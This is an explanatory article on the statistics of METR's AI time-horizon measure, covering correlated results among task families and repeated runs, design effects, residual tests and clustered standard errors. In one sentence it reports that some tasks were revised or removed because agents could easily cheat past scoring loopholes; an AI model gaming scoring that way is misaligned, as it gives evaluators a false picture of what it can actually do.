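# Dependence among related tasks and repeated runs when AI agent success is regressed on task length

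## How agent success is regressed on task length, and where independence is assumed

The time horizon of an AI agent measures its ability in human working time. An agent here is a language model together with the software that lets it run commands and use tools. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their chart of this trend is now often cited in arguments about the pace of AI.

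METR estimates an agent's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures, but these outcomes are correlated. Many of the tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as several levels of one puzzle, and each agent attempts each task several times. An agent that does well on one task in a family tends to do well on the others, and an agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again. The data therefore contain less information than the same number of unrelated trials would. Psychometricians encountered the same problem in school examinations, as did survey statisticians when they sampled people by household or village.

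### The fitted curve

METR first turns every run, meaning one attempt by one agent at one task, into a success or a failure. Many tasks are pass-or-fail by nature. Where the score is continuous, METR sets a threshold at the level of human performance. It then fits a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to each agent separately:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

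Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, and t is the time the task takes a human: the geometric mean of the successful human attempts or, failing those, an expert's estimate. The fit supplies the other two numbers, h and β. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β governs how fast success falls away as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p, which a March 2026 research note from METR writes as

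horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

so that the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). A shallow slope puts the 80% horizon far below the 50% one.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length on the original tasks, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The 80% formula uses natural logarithms, which convert the slope to about 0.87. With that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which agrees with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues reported.

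To choose h and β, METR maximises a weighted log-likelihood, a sum over tasks:

Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

S is the fraction of the agent's runs at the task that succeeded. The weight w is the inverse square root of the number of tasks in the family, so each task in a larger family counts for less. Because S is a rate, six successes in eight runs contribute the same amount to the sum as three in four would for the same task. More runs make S more accurate but don't increase the task's influence on the curve.

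The logarithms make some tasks much more influential than others. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9% chance of success on an easy task, one failure there greatly lowers the likelihood, so the fit flattens the slope to compensate. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, then its top-scoring agent, by recoding every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The agent's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had strictly improved, because the fitted curve became steeper. Until 3 March 2026, a flaw in the code also flattened the curve by subtracting a penalty on β² in the fit. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20%.

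Summing log-likelihoods across runs assumes that the runs are independent, because it is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, which gives the joint probability only under independence. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the unweighted fit is maximum likelihood under a model in which runs are independent and the chance of success depends only on the agent and the task's length. They call that assumption "certainly wrong", but add that the success curve may still be right, since an average can be correct even when the observations behind it are correlated. Correlation does make the standard errors from ordinary regression software unreliable, but METR does not use them. It gets its intervals from a bootstrap that resamples task families, tasks and runs.

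### The tasks and the runs

METR (2026) released its current family of estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It removed 15 of the original suite's 170 tasks and added 73, for a total of 228. The shortest are 66 "software atomic actions", single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Another 157 belong to HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from about a minute to 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues give examples that include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation (nine minutes) and speeding up a trading program with custom graphics-card code (eight hours). The last five are RE-Bench problems, which are machine-learning research engineering tasks rated at eight hours each.

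Nguyen and Fithian group these tasks into 79 families. Each family contains 1 to 20 tasks, with an average just under three. METR says it typically runs each agent eight times per task, but on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it refers to launching six runs. At eight runs per task, one agent produces about 1,800 results.

Tasks are scarcest at the lengths that matter most for the strongest agents. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just 5 of them; the other 26 have estimated times. Adding tasks does narrow the interval. With the original suite, which had 14 such tasks, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the point estimate. With the larger suite, it is 2.3 times.

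METR updated the measurement again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on capabilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. The counts of families and runs above are from Time Horizon 1.1, the suite analysed both in METR's March note and by Nguyen and Fithian.

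### Local independence

METR's regression borrows from item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models a test-taker's chance of answering a question from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. A common version is

logit P = a(θ − b)

where logit P is the logarithm of the odds P/(1 − P), θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. The time horizon regression has the same form, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. (The steepness belongs to the agent in METR's version, and to the question in the usual one.)

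Models of this kind assume local independence, which means that answers are independent given the person's ability and the difficulty of the questions. This is a weaker assumption than plain independence. Across a class of pupils, right answers to two arithmetic questions are correlated because able pupils get both right. Local independence allows this correlation as long as ability and difficulty fully explain it. It fails when something else links the answers, as when several questions depend on one reading passage (psychometricians call such a set a testlet) and a pupil who misreads the passage gets them all wrong.

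In ordinary item response theory, the analyst estimates a question's difficulty, b, from the answers. A question that is unexpectedly hard for everyone gets a high b, so its extra difficulty doesn't remain in the residual. METR instead fixes difficulty in advance using human time, a departure that Kwa and colleagues note, so that it can express horizons in minutes and hours. As a result, anything besides length that makes a task easy or hard for agents stays in the residual. This makes the residuals correlated across all runs of that task and, if the cause is common to a family, across all tasks in that family.

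That residual is large. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined the chance of success, GPT-5 would have about a 50% chance on each of these tasks, and six independent runs would all have the same outcome on only about one task in 32. A 50% success rate at a given length is thus mostly an average over tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't.

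Some of the variation in difficulty that seems specific to individual tasks may come from fitting the wrong curve. Nguyen and Fithian modeled difficulty as a flexible function of human time and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line in log time elsewhere. A straight line fitted through the flat stretch misestimates difficulty in the same direction for tasks of similar length, whether or not they share a family. A better curve would remove that part of the dependence but not the differences among tasks of equal length.

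### Splitting the residual

The causes of dependence are easier to keep apart if the log-odds of success has a separate term for each:

logit p = β(log h − log t) + δ(family) + u(task) + γ(agent, family) + v(agent, task)

A positive value of any of the last four terms makes success on a task more likely than expected from its length. Suppose a family consists of several levels of symbolic regression problems, in which the agent must recover a formula from data. If such problems suit language models in general, δ is positive, and every agent is more likely to succeed on every level. A level with confusing instructions has a negative u, which lowers every agent's chance of success on that level only. γ is positive for an agent that is unusually good at symbolic regression compared with other agents, and v is positive if an agent happens to find the trick in one particular problem and negative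 if it happens to miss it.

All agents share δ and u, because these are properties of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues saw the effect in their horizon estimates, whose errors were highly correlated between agents. If a suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for their length, every agent's estimated horizon rises. The same paper reports an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different agents can complete, though part of this must be due to length, since short tasks are easy for nearly every agent.

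Errors in human timing also end up in u, because the regression treats t as exactly known. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. If a task is recorded at four times its true length and the slope is 0.6 per doubling, its u is +1.2. That is enough to raise a predicted 50% to 77%, and every agent with a similar slope benefits alike. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the results, which widened the intervals around horizons by 14%.

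The terms γ and v differ from agent to agent and can affect an agent's estimated horizon. For example, when METR recomputed Claude Opus 4.6's horizon without the publicly available tasks, it fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most agents' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from removing the five RE-Bench problems, which reward a kind of optimisation work that this agent does especially well. METR assigns those five problems to separate families, so a real γ can extend across more than one of METR's families.

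Runs are independent only given all five terms, which together fix the agent's probability of success on a task. Each run is then a new draw with that probability. If the model omits v, runs of the same agent on the same task become correlated. If it also omits u, runs of different agents on that task become correlated too. If it omits δ and γ as well, the correlation extends to runs on different tasks in the same family.

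Data from a single agent can be used to estimate only the sums δ + γ and u + v, not the shared and agent-specific terms separately. The uncertainty of one agent's horizon depends only on these sums. The separate terms matter when comparing two agents on the same tasks, because the shared terms largely cancel. The closest published model to this decomposition is the second of two proposed by Nguyen and Fithian. It has a family term, a task term and a correlation among each agent's runs on the same task, but no term for an agent's particular strength in a family.

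### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Two quantities from survey statistics measure how much clustering costs. A cluster is any group of observations that one expects to be correlated, here the runs of one task or the tasks of one family. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = (variance between clusters) / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

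The intraclass correlation is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. It is zero when observations from the same cluster are no more alike than observations from different clusters, and one when every observation in a cluster gives the same result. In the latter case, a second observation from the cluster adds no information.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate, compared with the same number of independent observations. For a simple average over clusters of equal size m, it is

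D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Each observation shares its cluster with m − 1 others, and its covariance with each of them is ρ times the variance of a single observation. Dividing the number of observations by D gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision.

To illustrate the orders of magnitude, suppose an agent is tested on a suite about the size of METR's, with 80 families of 3 tasks and 8 runs of each task. All the tasks are near the agent's horizon, so it succeeds about half the time. A single result, scored 0 or 1, then has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose 0.05 of this variance is between families, 0.10 is between tasks within a family, and 0.10 is between runs of the same task.

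| Level | Number of units | Variance at this level | Contribution to the variance of the average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 80 | 0.05 | 0.05/80 = 0.000625 |
| Tasks within families | 240 | 0.10 | 0.10/240 = 0.000417 |
| Runs within tasks | 1,920 | 0.10 | 0.10/1,920 = 0.000052 |
| Total | | 0.25 | 0.001094 |

Two runs of the same task have a correlation of (0.05 + 0.10)/0.25 = 0.6, and two runs of different tasks in the same family have a correlation of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The 0.6 is realistic. Near GPT-5's horizon, roughly a third of tasks always succeeded, a third always failed and the rest succeeded half the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.67, or slightly less because some tasks always succeeded or always failed by luck. The split of variance between families (0.05) and tasks (0.10) is an assumption, chosen for round numbers. These variances are on the probability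 scale, whereas δ, u, γ and v are on the log-odds scale, and no fixed factor converts one to the other.

If the 1,920 runs were independent, the variance of the average success rate would be 0.25/1,920, or 0.00013. The actual variance is 8.4 times as large. The formula for D, extended to two levels, gives the same factor. Each run has 7 other runs in its own task and 16 in the other two tasks of its family, so the factor is 1 + 7 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.2 = 8.4. The effective sample size is about 229, slightly fewer than the number of tasks. The standard error is 3.3 percentage points, whereas treating the runs as independent would give 1.1.

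METR's likelihood uses one success rate per task, which accounts for dependence among repeated runs but not among tasks in the same family. In the example, a task's success rate over eight runs has a variance of 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10/8 = 0.1625, and the rates of two tasks in one family have a correlation of 0.05/0.1625, or 0.31. Treating the 240 rates as independent would still understate the variance of their average by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.31, or about 1.6. For a fitted slope or horizon, the factor also depends on how each family's tasks are distributed across task lengths.

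## Tasks that share a family, a codebase or a setup

### Why results within a family agree

The simplest reason an agent's results agree within a family is that the tasks require the same skill. In a crossword family that Kwa and colleagues describe, one task is to create a 3×3 puzzle and another a 5×5. Every size requires finding words that fit together in both directions. An agent that writes a search program for the small grid can use the same approach on the large one, while an agent that guesses at words will probably fail at every size but the smallest.

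A shared codebase has a similar effect. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues (real bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects, and 231 of them come from Django, a framework for building websites. When Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons on this benchmark, they treated all issues from one repository as a family. Fixing any issue in a repository involves learning how the same code is organised, and already knowing this can save a lot of time. When METR gave outside contractors issues from one of its own repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. For example, one issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

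Tasks in a family usually share software too. In METR's task format, one program sets up and scores all the tasks in a family, so a bug in it can fail every variant, and a loophole can let an agent pass them all without doing the work. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR changed the definitions of 40 tasks and removed others, usually because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat.

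Finally, solutions to a family's tasks may have leaked into models' training data. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin (2026) checked the HCAST families in the original suite against METR's published contamination ratings. Of the 35 families Witkin could identify, 11 have tasks with public solutions, and another 10 have public tasks without public solutions. Witkin concludes that leaks inflated some results much more than others. The counts show how many families were exposed, but they don't measure how much the exposure helped agents. METR's recalculation without the public tasks suggests that the effect was modest for most agents.

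These causes affect different terms of the earlier decomposition. A broken scoring program lowers every agent's success rate, so its effect is part of δ, the family effect common to all agents. The effect of a leaked solution is part of δ if every developer trained on the solution, and part of γ, the advantage of one agent in one family, if only one developer did.

Nearly identical tasks can still give different results. In an HCAST family called Local Research TeX, the agent must find a fact hidden in a collection of documents. One task requires a number from "the AR report". Kwa and colleagues made a harder version by scrambling the file names and no longer naming the report. Human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes. At METR's average slope, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 should have fallen from 34% to about 21%, but it rose to 50%. In the original, o1 often searched for the phrase "AR report",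 found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. A family effect therefore explains only part of the residual, and the terms for individual tasks, u and v, remain.

### Where one family ends and another begins

The 2025 paper divided 97 HCAST tasks into 46 families, an average of 2.1 tasks each. It divided the 66 atomic actions, which take people seconds, into 5 families, an average of 13.2 each. These families cover choosing a file, sending an alert to the right team, choosing how to respond to a request, completing a word of code and doing arithmetic.

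Deciding which tasks belong to the same family is a matter of judgement. Kwa and colleagues define a family as a group of similar tasks, and METR's research note of March 2026 calls them "somewhat similar". METR counts each RE-Bench problem as its own family, but the 2025 paper also lists the original seven under three headings, according to whether the agent must reduce a program's running time, reduce a model's prediction error or raise a win rate. One could equally call them a single family, since all are eight-hour machine-learning problems with a score to optimise. The choice matters because RE-Bench supplies five of the suite's few very long tasks. If results on these five had an intraclass correlation of 0.5, they would carry as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent tasks.

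If families are defined too narrowly, tasks in different families are still correlated, and an analysis that treats families as independent understates the uncertainty. Defining families more broadly avoids this but leaves fewer independent units to estimate from.

Some correlation already exists between tasks in different METR families. Kwa and colleagues list "blackbox" and "symbolic regression" among the tasks that models find hardest for their length. Both require the agent to work out a hidden function while limiting its queries. They also score tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 properties each has, such as a limited resource or no way for the agent to check its answer. Each additional property lowers the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to the prediction from length, and the score explains a quarter of the variation in the gap between actual and predicted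 success. Messy tasks therefore tend to have negative residuals even when they belong to unrelated families.

Task authors may also link families, because someone who writes vague instructions may do so in several. Witkin notes that 140 engineers made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks, about four each, so many tasks have human times from the same people. A statistical model can include a term for each engineer if METR's records identify them, so Witkin goes too far in arguing that this overlap makes proper confidence intervals for the human times impossible. The effect of any one engineer is also small. If an engineer takes twice as long as others and is one of three whose times METR averages, the recorded length rises by a third of a doubling, which changes the log-odds by 0.2 at a slope of 0.6.

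An error common to all the engineers distorts horizon estimates much more. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. SWE-bench Verified may contain such an error. Its human times are annotators' guesses, sorted into four ranges. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt four issues that were rated at under 15 minutes and assigned a length of 3.9 minutes. The contractors averaged 32.9 minutes. If this holds for the whole range, every issue in it looks harder than its assigned length implies, whichever repository it comes from, so treating repositories as families would not correct the error.

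The atomic actions and HCAST also differ in setup. METR staff timed the atomic actions with a web application that started the clock after the general instructions, and the agents answered through a simple prompt. For HCAST, contractors worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and their times include reading the instructions. Success rates jump between tasks under a minute and tasks over a minute. Because length and setup change at the same point, the regression cannot separate their effects.

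### The tasks between one and four hours

shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, complained that very few tasks lay behind the progress of that year. The horizons of the best agents had risen from about one hour to four, and only 14 tasks in the original suite had lengths in that range. Most HCAST tasks of roughly this length are either machine-learning engineering or "capture the flag" contests, in which the contestant breaks into a computer system to find a hidden string. A developer that trained on these two topics, for whatever reason, would raise its agent's horizon.

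The figure of 14 understates the evidence, because tasks outside the range also affect the fit. In a logistic regression, the information a task provides about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. At METR's average slope, an agent has a 77% chance of success on a task a quarter as long as its horizon. A task that short, or one four times as long as the horizon, provides 71% as much information as a task at the horizon. A task sixteen times shorter or longer still provides 30%. An estimated horizon of two hours therefore depends substantially on tasks from half an hour to eight hours long. shash42 also recovered the exponential trend from each agent's overall accuracy alone, using a fixed slope, which would be surprising if horizons depended on a handful of tasks.

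This extra information depends on the logistic curve having the right shape. One commenter on the post re-estimated the horizons by local regression, which uses only tasks of nearby length. The trend was similar, but the intervals were somewhat wider.

The complaint about topics is harder to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes, solved none of the six tasks that take between two and four hours. Most were cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about training the model in cybersecurity. At the average slope, the expected success rate on these tasks is about 29%. If all 48 runs were independent, the probability of every run failing would be about one in ten million. If the agent always succeeded or always failed at a given task, and the six tasks were independent, the probability would be 13%. If a common topic made the six equivalent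 to two independent tasks, it would be 51%. Because the six tasks are few and related, the model's failure on them is weak evidence about anything, including Anthropic's training choices.

METR's expansion of the suite tested how much the choice of tasks matters. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for o3 rose from 94 to 121. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. GPT-5's 55% rise is large, but the new estimate is within the original interval of 68 to 281 minutes.

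METR does not dispute that the suite is small. In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, one of the 2025 paper's main authors says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. In a comment under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author also explains that METR made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

### Detecting dependence from the residuals

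Psychometricians often test for local dependence with a statistic called Q3, which Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. To apply it here, one fits the model and subtracts the predicted success rate from the observed one for every agent on every task. Q3 for a pair of tasks is the correlation between these residuals across agents. Suppose four agents have residuals of +0.3, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.2 on a small crossword, and +0.2, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.3 on a large one. Q3 is then 0.16/0.18, or 0.89, because the agents that did better than expected on one puzzle also did better than expected on the other.

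Under local independence, Q3 should be close to zero, averaging about −1/(number of tasks − 1) because the model estimates ability from the same answers. Psychometricians commonly investigate pairs of tasks with a Q3 above 0.2.

Q3 mostly detects γ. Calculating a correlation subtracts each task's average residual, which largely cancels any advantage that all agents share. The cancellation is imperfect when the model fixes difficulty by human time, as METR's does. For example, a u of +1.2 raises a predicted 50% chance of success to 77%, a residual of 0.27. An agent with a predicted chance of 99% has almost no room to improve, so its residual on the same task is below 0.01. Any two tasks of equal length that are both unexpectedly easy will show this pattern across agents, so their Q3 will be positive even if they have nothing else in common. An analyst should therefore estimate each task's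 difficulty from the results before calculating Q3.

Nguyen and Fithian analysed only 26 agents, so the Q3 for each pair of tasks has a standard error of about 0.2 when the true value is zero. The real error is probably larger, because successive models from one developer resemble each other. The 228 tasks form 25,878 pairs, and roughly 650 of these would exceed 0.39 by chance, so searching for the highest values would turn up many false links. Averaging Q3 over a group chosen beforehand, such as all the cybersecurity contests, is more reliable. This average can be computed even if each contest is its own family, whereas Q3 within a family requires at least two tasks.

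The intraclass correlation of the residuals measures something else, the extent to which one agent's results cluster by family. It includes δ as well as γ. The standard estimate comes from an analysis of variance:

ρ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

B is the mean square between families, which measures how much the family averages differ. W is the mean square within families, and m is the family size (or a suitable average if sizes differ). If families have no effect, B and W are about equal and ρ is near zero.

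A family with one task contributes nothing to W. Repeated runs cannot show whether its residual comes from the family or the task. The number of comparisons available within families equals the number of tasks minus the number of families, whatever the family sizes. For HCAST in the 2025 paper, this is 97 − 46 = 51. The atomic actions add another 61, but these are almost useless with recent agents, which succeed on 97 to 100% of them and so have hardly any residuals to compare.

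Fifty-one comparisons give only a rough estimate. If the 46 families had two tasks each and the true correlation was 0.3, the standard error would be about 0.13, and an interval would run from roughly 0.04 to 0.56, which includes both negligible and large family effects. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a model with family effects to all 26 agents together, which helps estimate each task's difficulty but does not add families. Their paper plots the combined spread of family and task effects and gives no separate figure for families.

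### The clustered standard error

An analyst can also allow for dependence without estimating ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, a tool from the social sciences, for benchmarks whose questions come in groups. For an average score s̄ over n questions, it is

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster. If questions in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the questions are unrelated, the products cancel.

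Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM poses each mathematics problem in ten languages. The last column of the table gives the intraclass correlation that, under the design-effect formula, would produce the measured ratio if all clusters were the same size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Questions per cluster | Clustered SE / ordinary SE | Implied ρ |
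|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The implied values for DROP and RACE-H are somewhat too high because their passages have unequal numbers of questions. Even so, correlation varies greatly between benchmarks of similar design, so a value from reading comprehension can't be used to estimate the correlation among agent tasks. The ratio also depends on cluster size. METR's families are closer in size to RACE-H's clusters than to DROP's, and for equal families of three, the correlation of 0.31 in the earlier example would give a ratio of about 1.3.

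Repositories can form far larger clusters. In SWE-bench Verified, a randomly chosen issue belongs to a repository with 129 issues on average, because so many issues come from Django. If the intraclass correlation were only 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 128 × 0.05, or 7.4. The ordinary standard error would be too small by a factor of 2.7, and the 500 issues would provide as much information as 67 independent ones. The clustered standard error would not reliably account for this, because its formula estimates the correlation from the variation among clusters, and here there are only 12, one of which holds 46% of the data. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small in such cases.

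METR's suite is in a better position because it has 79 families. Nguyen and Fithian use families as the units when they calculate intervals for their models' predictive accuracy, and they hold out whole families when they test predictions. Otherwise a model could predict one crossword from another in the same family, and its accuracy on new kinds of task would look better than it is.

### Why the slope can suffer less than the horizon

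Miller's formula applies to an average score, whereas a time horizon comes from a regression. The economist Brent Moulton worked out in the 1980s how clustering affects a regression slope. Compared with independent observations, the variance of the slope is larger by the factor

1 + [Var(n)/n̄ + n̄ − 1] ρₓ ρₑ

Here n̄ and Var(n) are the mean and variance of the number of tasks per family. ρₑ is the intraclass correlation of the residuals, and ρₓ is that of the predictor, here the logarithm of task length. ρₓ is near one if tasks in a family have similar lengths and near zero if lengths vary as much within families as across the suite.

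The two correlations multiply because a family distorts the slope only if its difficulty is unusual and its tasks are similar in length. Suppose a family is easier than expected. If all its tasks take about four hours, it raises the success rate at the long end and makes the curve look shallower. If its tasks are spread evenly across the full range of lengths, it raises the whole curve, which moves the horizon but barely changes the slope.

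With ρₓ set to one, the same formula applies to the regression line's position, meaning its height at the average task length. This is because the term that sets the height is the same for every task, so it doesn't vary within a family.

The average family in Time Horizon 1.1 has 2.9 tasks. If the atomic actions still form five families, they alone give the family sizes a variance of about 7, so 9 is a plausible total. The bracket is then 9/2.9 + 2.9 − 1, or 5.0. With ρₑ assumed to be 0.3, the results are:

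| Quantity and type of family | ρₓ | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the curve, any families | 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Slope, tasks in a family have similar lengths | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Slope, tasks in a family span most lengths | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Slope, lengths vary as much within families as overall | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The tasks in a family must vary very widely in length for the family to reach the lower rows. A family with tasks of 7.5 minutes, 30 minutes and 2 hours covers a sixteenfold range, and its variance on a scale of doublings is 4. Tasks spread evenly on that scale between one minute and 30 hours cover 10.8 doublings and have a variance of 9.7. If all families resembled this one, ρₓ would be 1 − 4/9.7, or 0.59, and the standard error of the slope would still grow by a factor of 1.4. The slope therefore has an advantage over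 the position in METR's suite, but probably a moderate one.

Moulton derived the factor for ordinary linear regression, so it is only a guide to a logistic fit. Tasks near the agent's horizon have the most influence on a logistic fit, so the large families of atomic actions have little effect for a recent agent. If the remaining families average 2.2 tasks with a variance of 3, the bracketed term falls to 2.6 and the variance of the position grows by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.5. The horizons of the strongest agents also lie well above the average task length, where errors in the slope shift the curve and add to the uncertainty from its position.

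## Repeated runs of the same task

Suppose an agent succeeds on all eight of its runs at a two-hour task. This is strong evidence about that task but weak evidence about two-hour tasks in general, because all eight runs may have succeeded simply because the task happens to suit the agent. The same agent might fail all eight runs at another two-hour task.

GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon roughly fit a pattern in which it always succeeds on a third of tasks, has a 50% chance on another third, and always fails on the rest. On one of these tasks picked at random, the agent's first run has a 50% chance of success. If that run succeeds, the task can't be one that the agent always fails, and the chance that the next run succeeds rises to 83%. After eight successes in a row, it is above 99%. But if an analyst knew that the task was one of the 50% tasks, the chance of a ninth success would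 still be 50%.

Runs are therefore independent given the agent's chance of success on the task, p, and correlated when p is unknown. The covariance between two runs of one task equals the variance of p across tasks. If p̄ is the average of p, a single run scored 0 or 1 has a variance of p̄(1 − p̄), so the intraclass correlation is

ρ = Var(p) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

For GPT-5 this gives (1/6)/(1/4), or 0.67.

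### When runs share more than the task

Sometimes runs are correlated even when p is known. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks with eight attempts at each, states that the attempts must be independent and identically distributed, given the task and a fixed configuration. An outage violates this condition because all eight runs of a task may fail together if the model provider's service goes down while they are in progress. A changed API also violates it because runs before and after the change no longer have the same chance of success.

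Smaller faults have similar effects. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list slow responses, rate limits, retries and timeouts among the causes of variation between runs. In their experiments, a query that took more than 120 seconds counted as a wrong answer, so a busy server could make several otherwise correct runs fail at once. Hosted models can also change without notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, fixed the agent versions and model names for hundreds of repeated runs, but point out that the provider can change the software, load and routing behind a model at any time.

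The effect of such faults on the data depends on the schedule. If an evaluator makes all eight runs of a task within an hour, an outage makes the task look impossible. If the evaluator spreads the runs over a week, the same outage removes one or two runs from each of many tasks, which lowers the average slightly without making any one task look hard. A change that lasts for the whole evaluation shifts every success rate, and comparing the runs can't reveal it.

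Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, checked 15,840 runs on programming problems for shared faults. They sent five numbered requests per problem. Pass rates differed by at most 1.4 percentage points between request numbers, and requests with adjacent numbers agreed no more often than others. These checks could not detect slow drift, because the provider processed the requests in an unknown order. They would also miss a cached answer that the provider returned all five times. Zhou and colleagues suggest recording the time of each request or interleaving requests for different problems.

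### The variance of an average with three levels

Assume from here on that runs are independent given p. The result of one run is then a sum of four parts:

result = μ + a(family) + b(task) + e(run)

μ is the agent's average success rate over all the kinds of task that the suite represents. The other terms are the family's deviation from μ, the task's deviation from its family's average, and the run's deviation from the task's p. Suppose the suite has F families of M tasks each, and the agent makes T runs at each task. The average result then contains the average of F family deviations, of F × M task deviations and of F × M × T run deviations. The variance of an average of independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by their number, and the variances of independent parts add up, so

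Var(average) = V(family)/F + V(task)/(FM) + V(run)/(FMT)

V(run) is the average of p(1 − p) over tasks. T appears only in the last term, so more runs can't reduce the first two.

In the running example, V(family) is 0.05 and the other two variances are 0.10. The table shows how changing the evaluation design affects the standard error of the average success rate.

| Design | Total runs | Variance | Standard error (points) | Change in variance |
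|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 families × 3 tasks × 8 runs | 1,920 | 0.00109 | 3.3 | |
| One run per task | 240 | 0.00146 | 3.8 | +33% |
| Twice the runs per task | 3,840 | 0.00107 | 3.3 | −2% |
| Twice the tasks per family | 3,840 | 0.00086 | 2.9 | −21% |
| Twice the families | 3,840 | 0.00055 | 2.3 | −50% |
| Unlimited runs per task | ∞ | 0.00104 | 3.2 | −5% |

Treating the original 1,920 runs as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of about 2.9. Without seven-eighths of those runs, the standard error would be 3.8 points instead of 3.3. Of the three designs that use 3,840 runs, only the one that doubles the number of families halves the variance.

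### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

Miller gives a rule for how much repetition helps when questions are unrelated. It assumes that the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a question is as likely to have a p of 0.1 as of 0.5 or 0.9. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs of one question is 1/6. With K runs per question, the variance of the average score, relative to one run, is

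(1 + 2/K)/3

Compared with a single run, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

Miller's assumption implies an intraclass correlation of 1/3. For a correlation of ρ, the ratio is ρ + (1 − ρ)/K, so repetition helps less when ρ is higher. At a correlation of 0.6, eight runs would reduce the variance by 35% if the tasks were unrelated. In the running example they reduce it by 25%, because repetition doesn't reduce the family term either.

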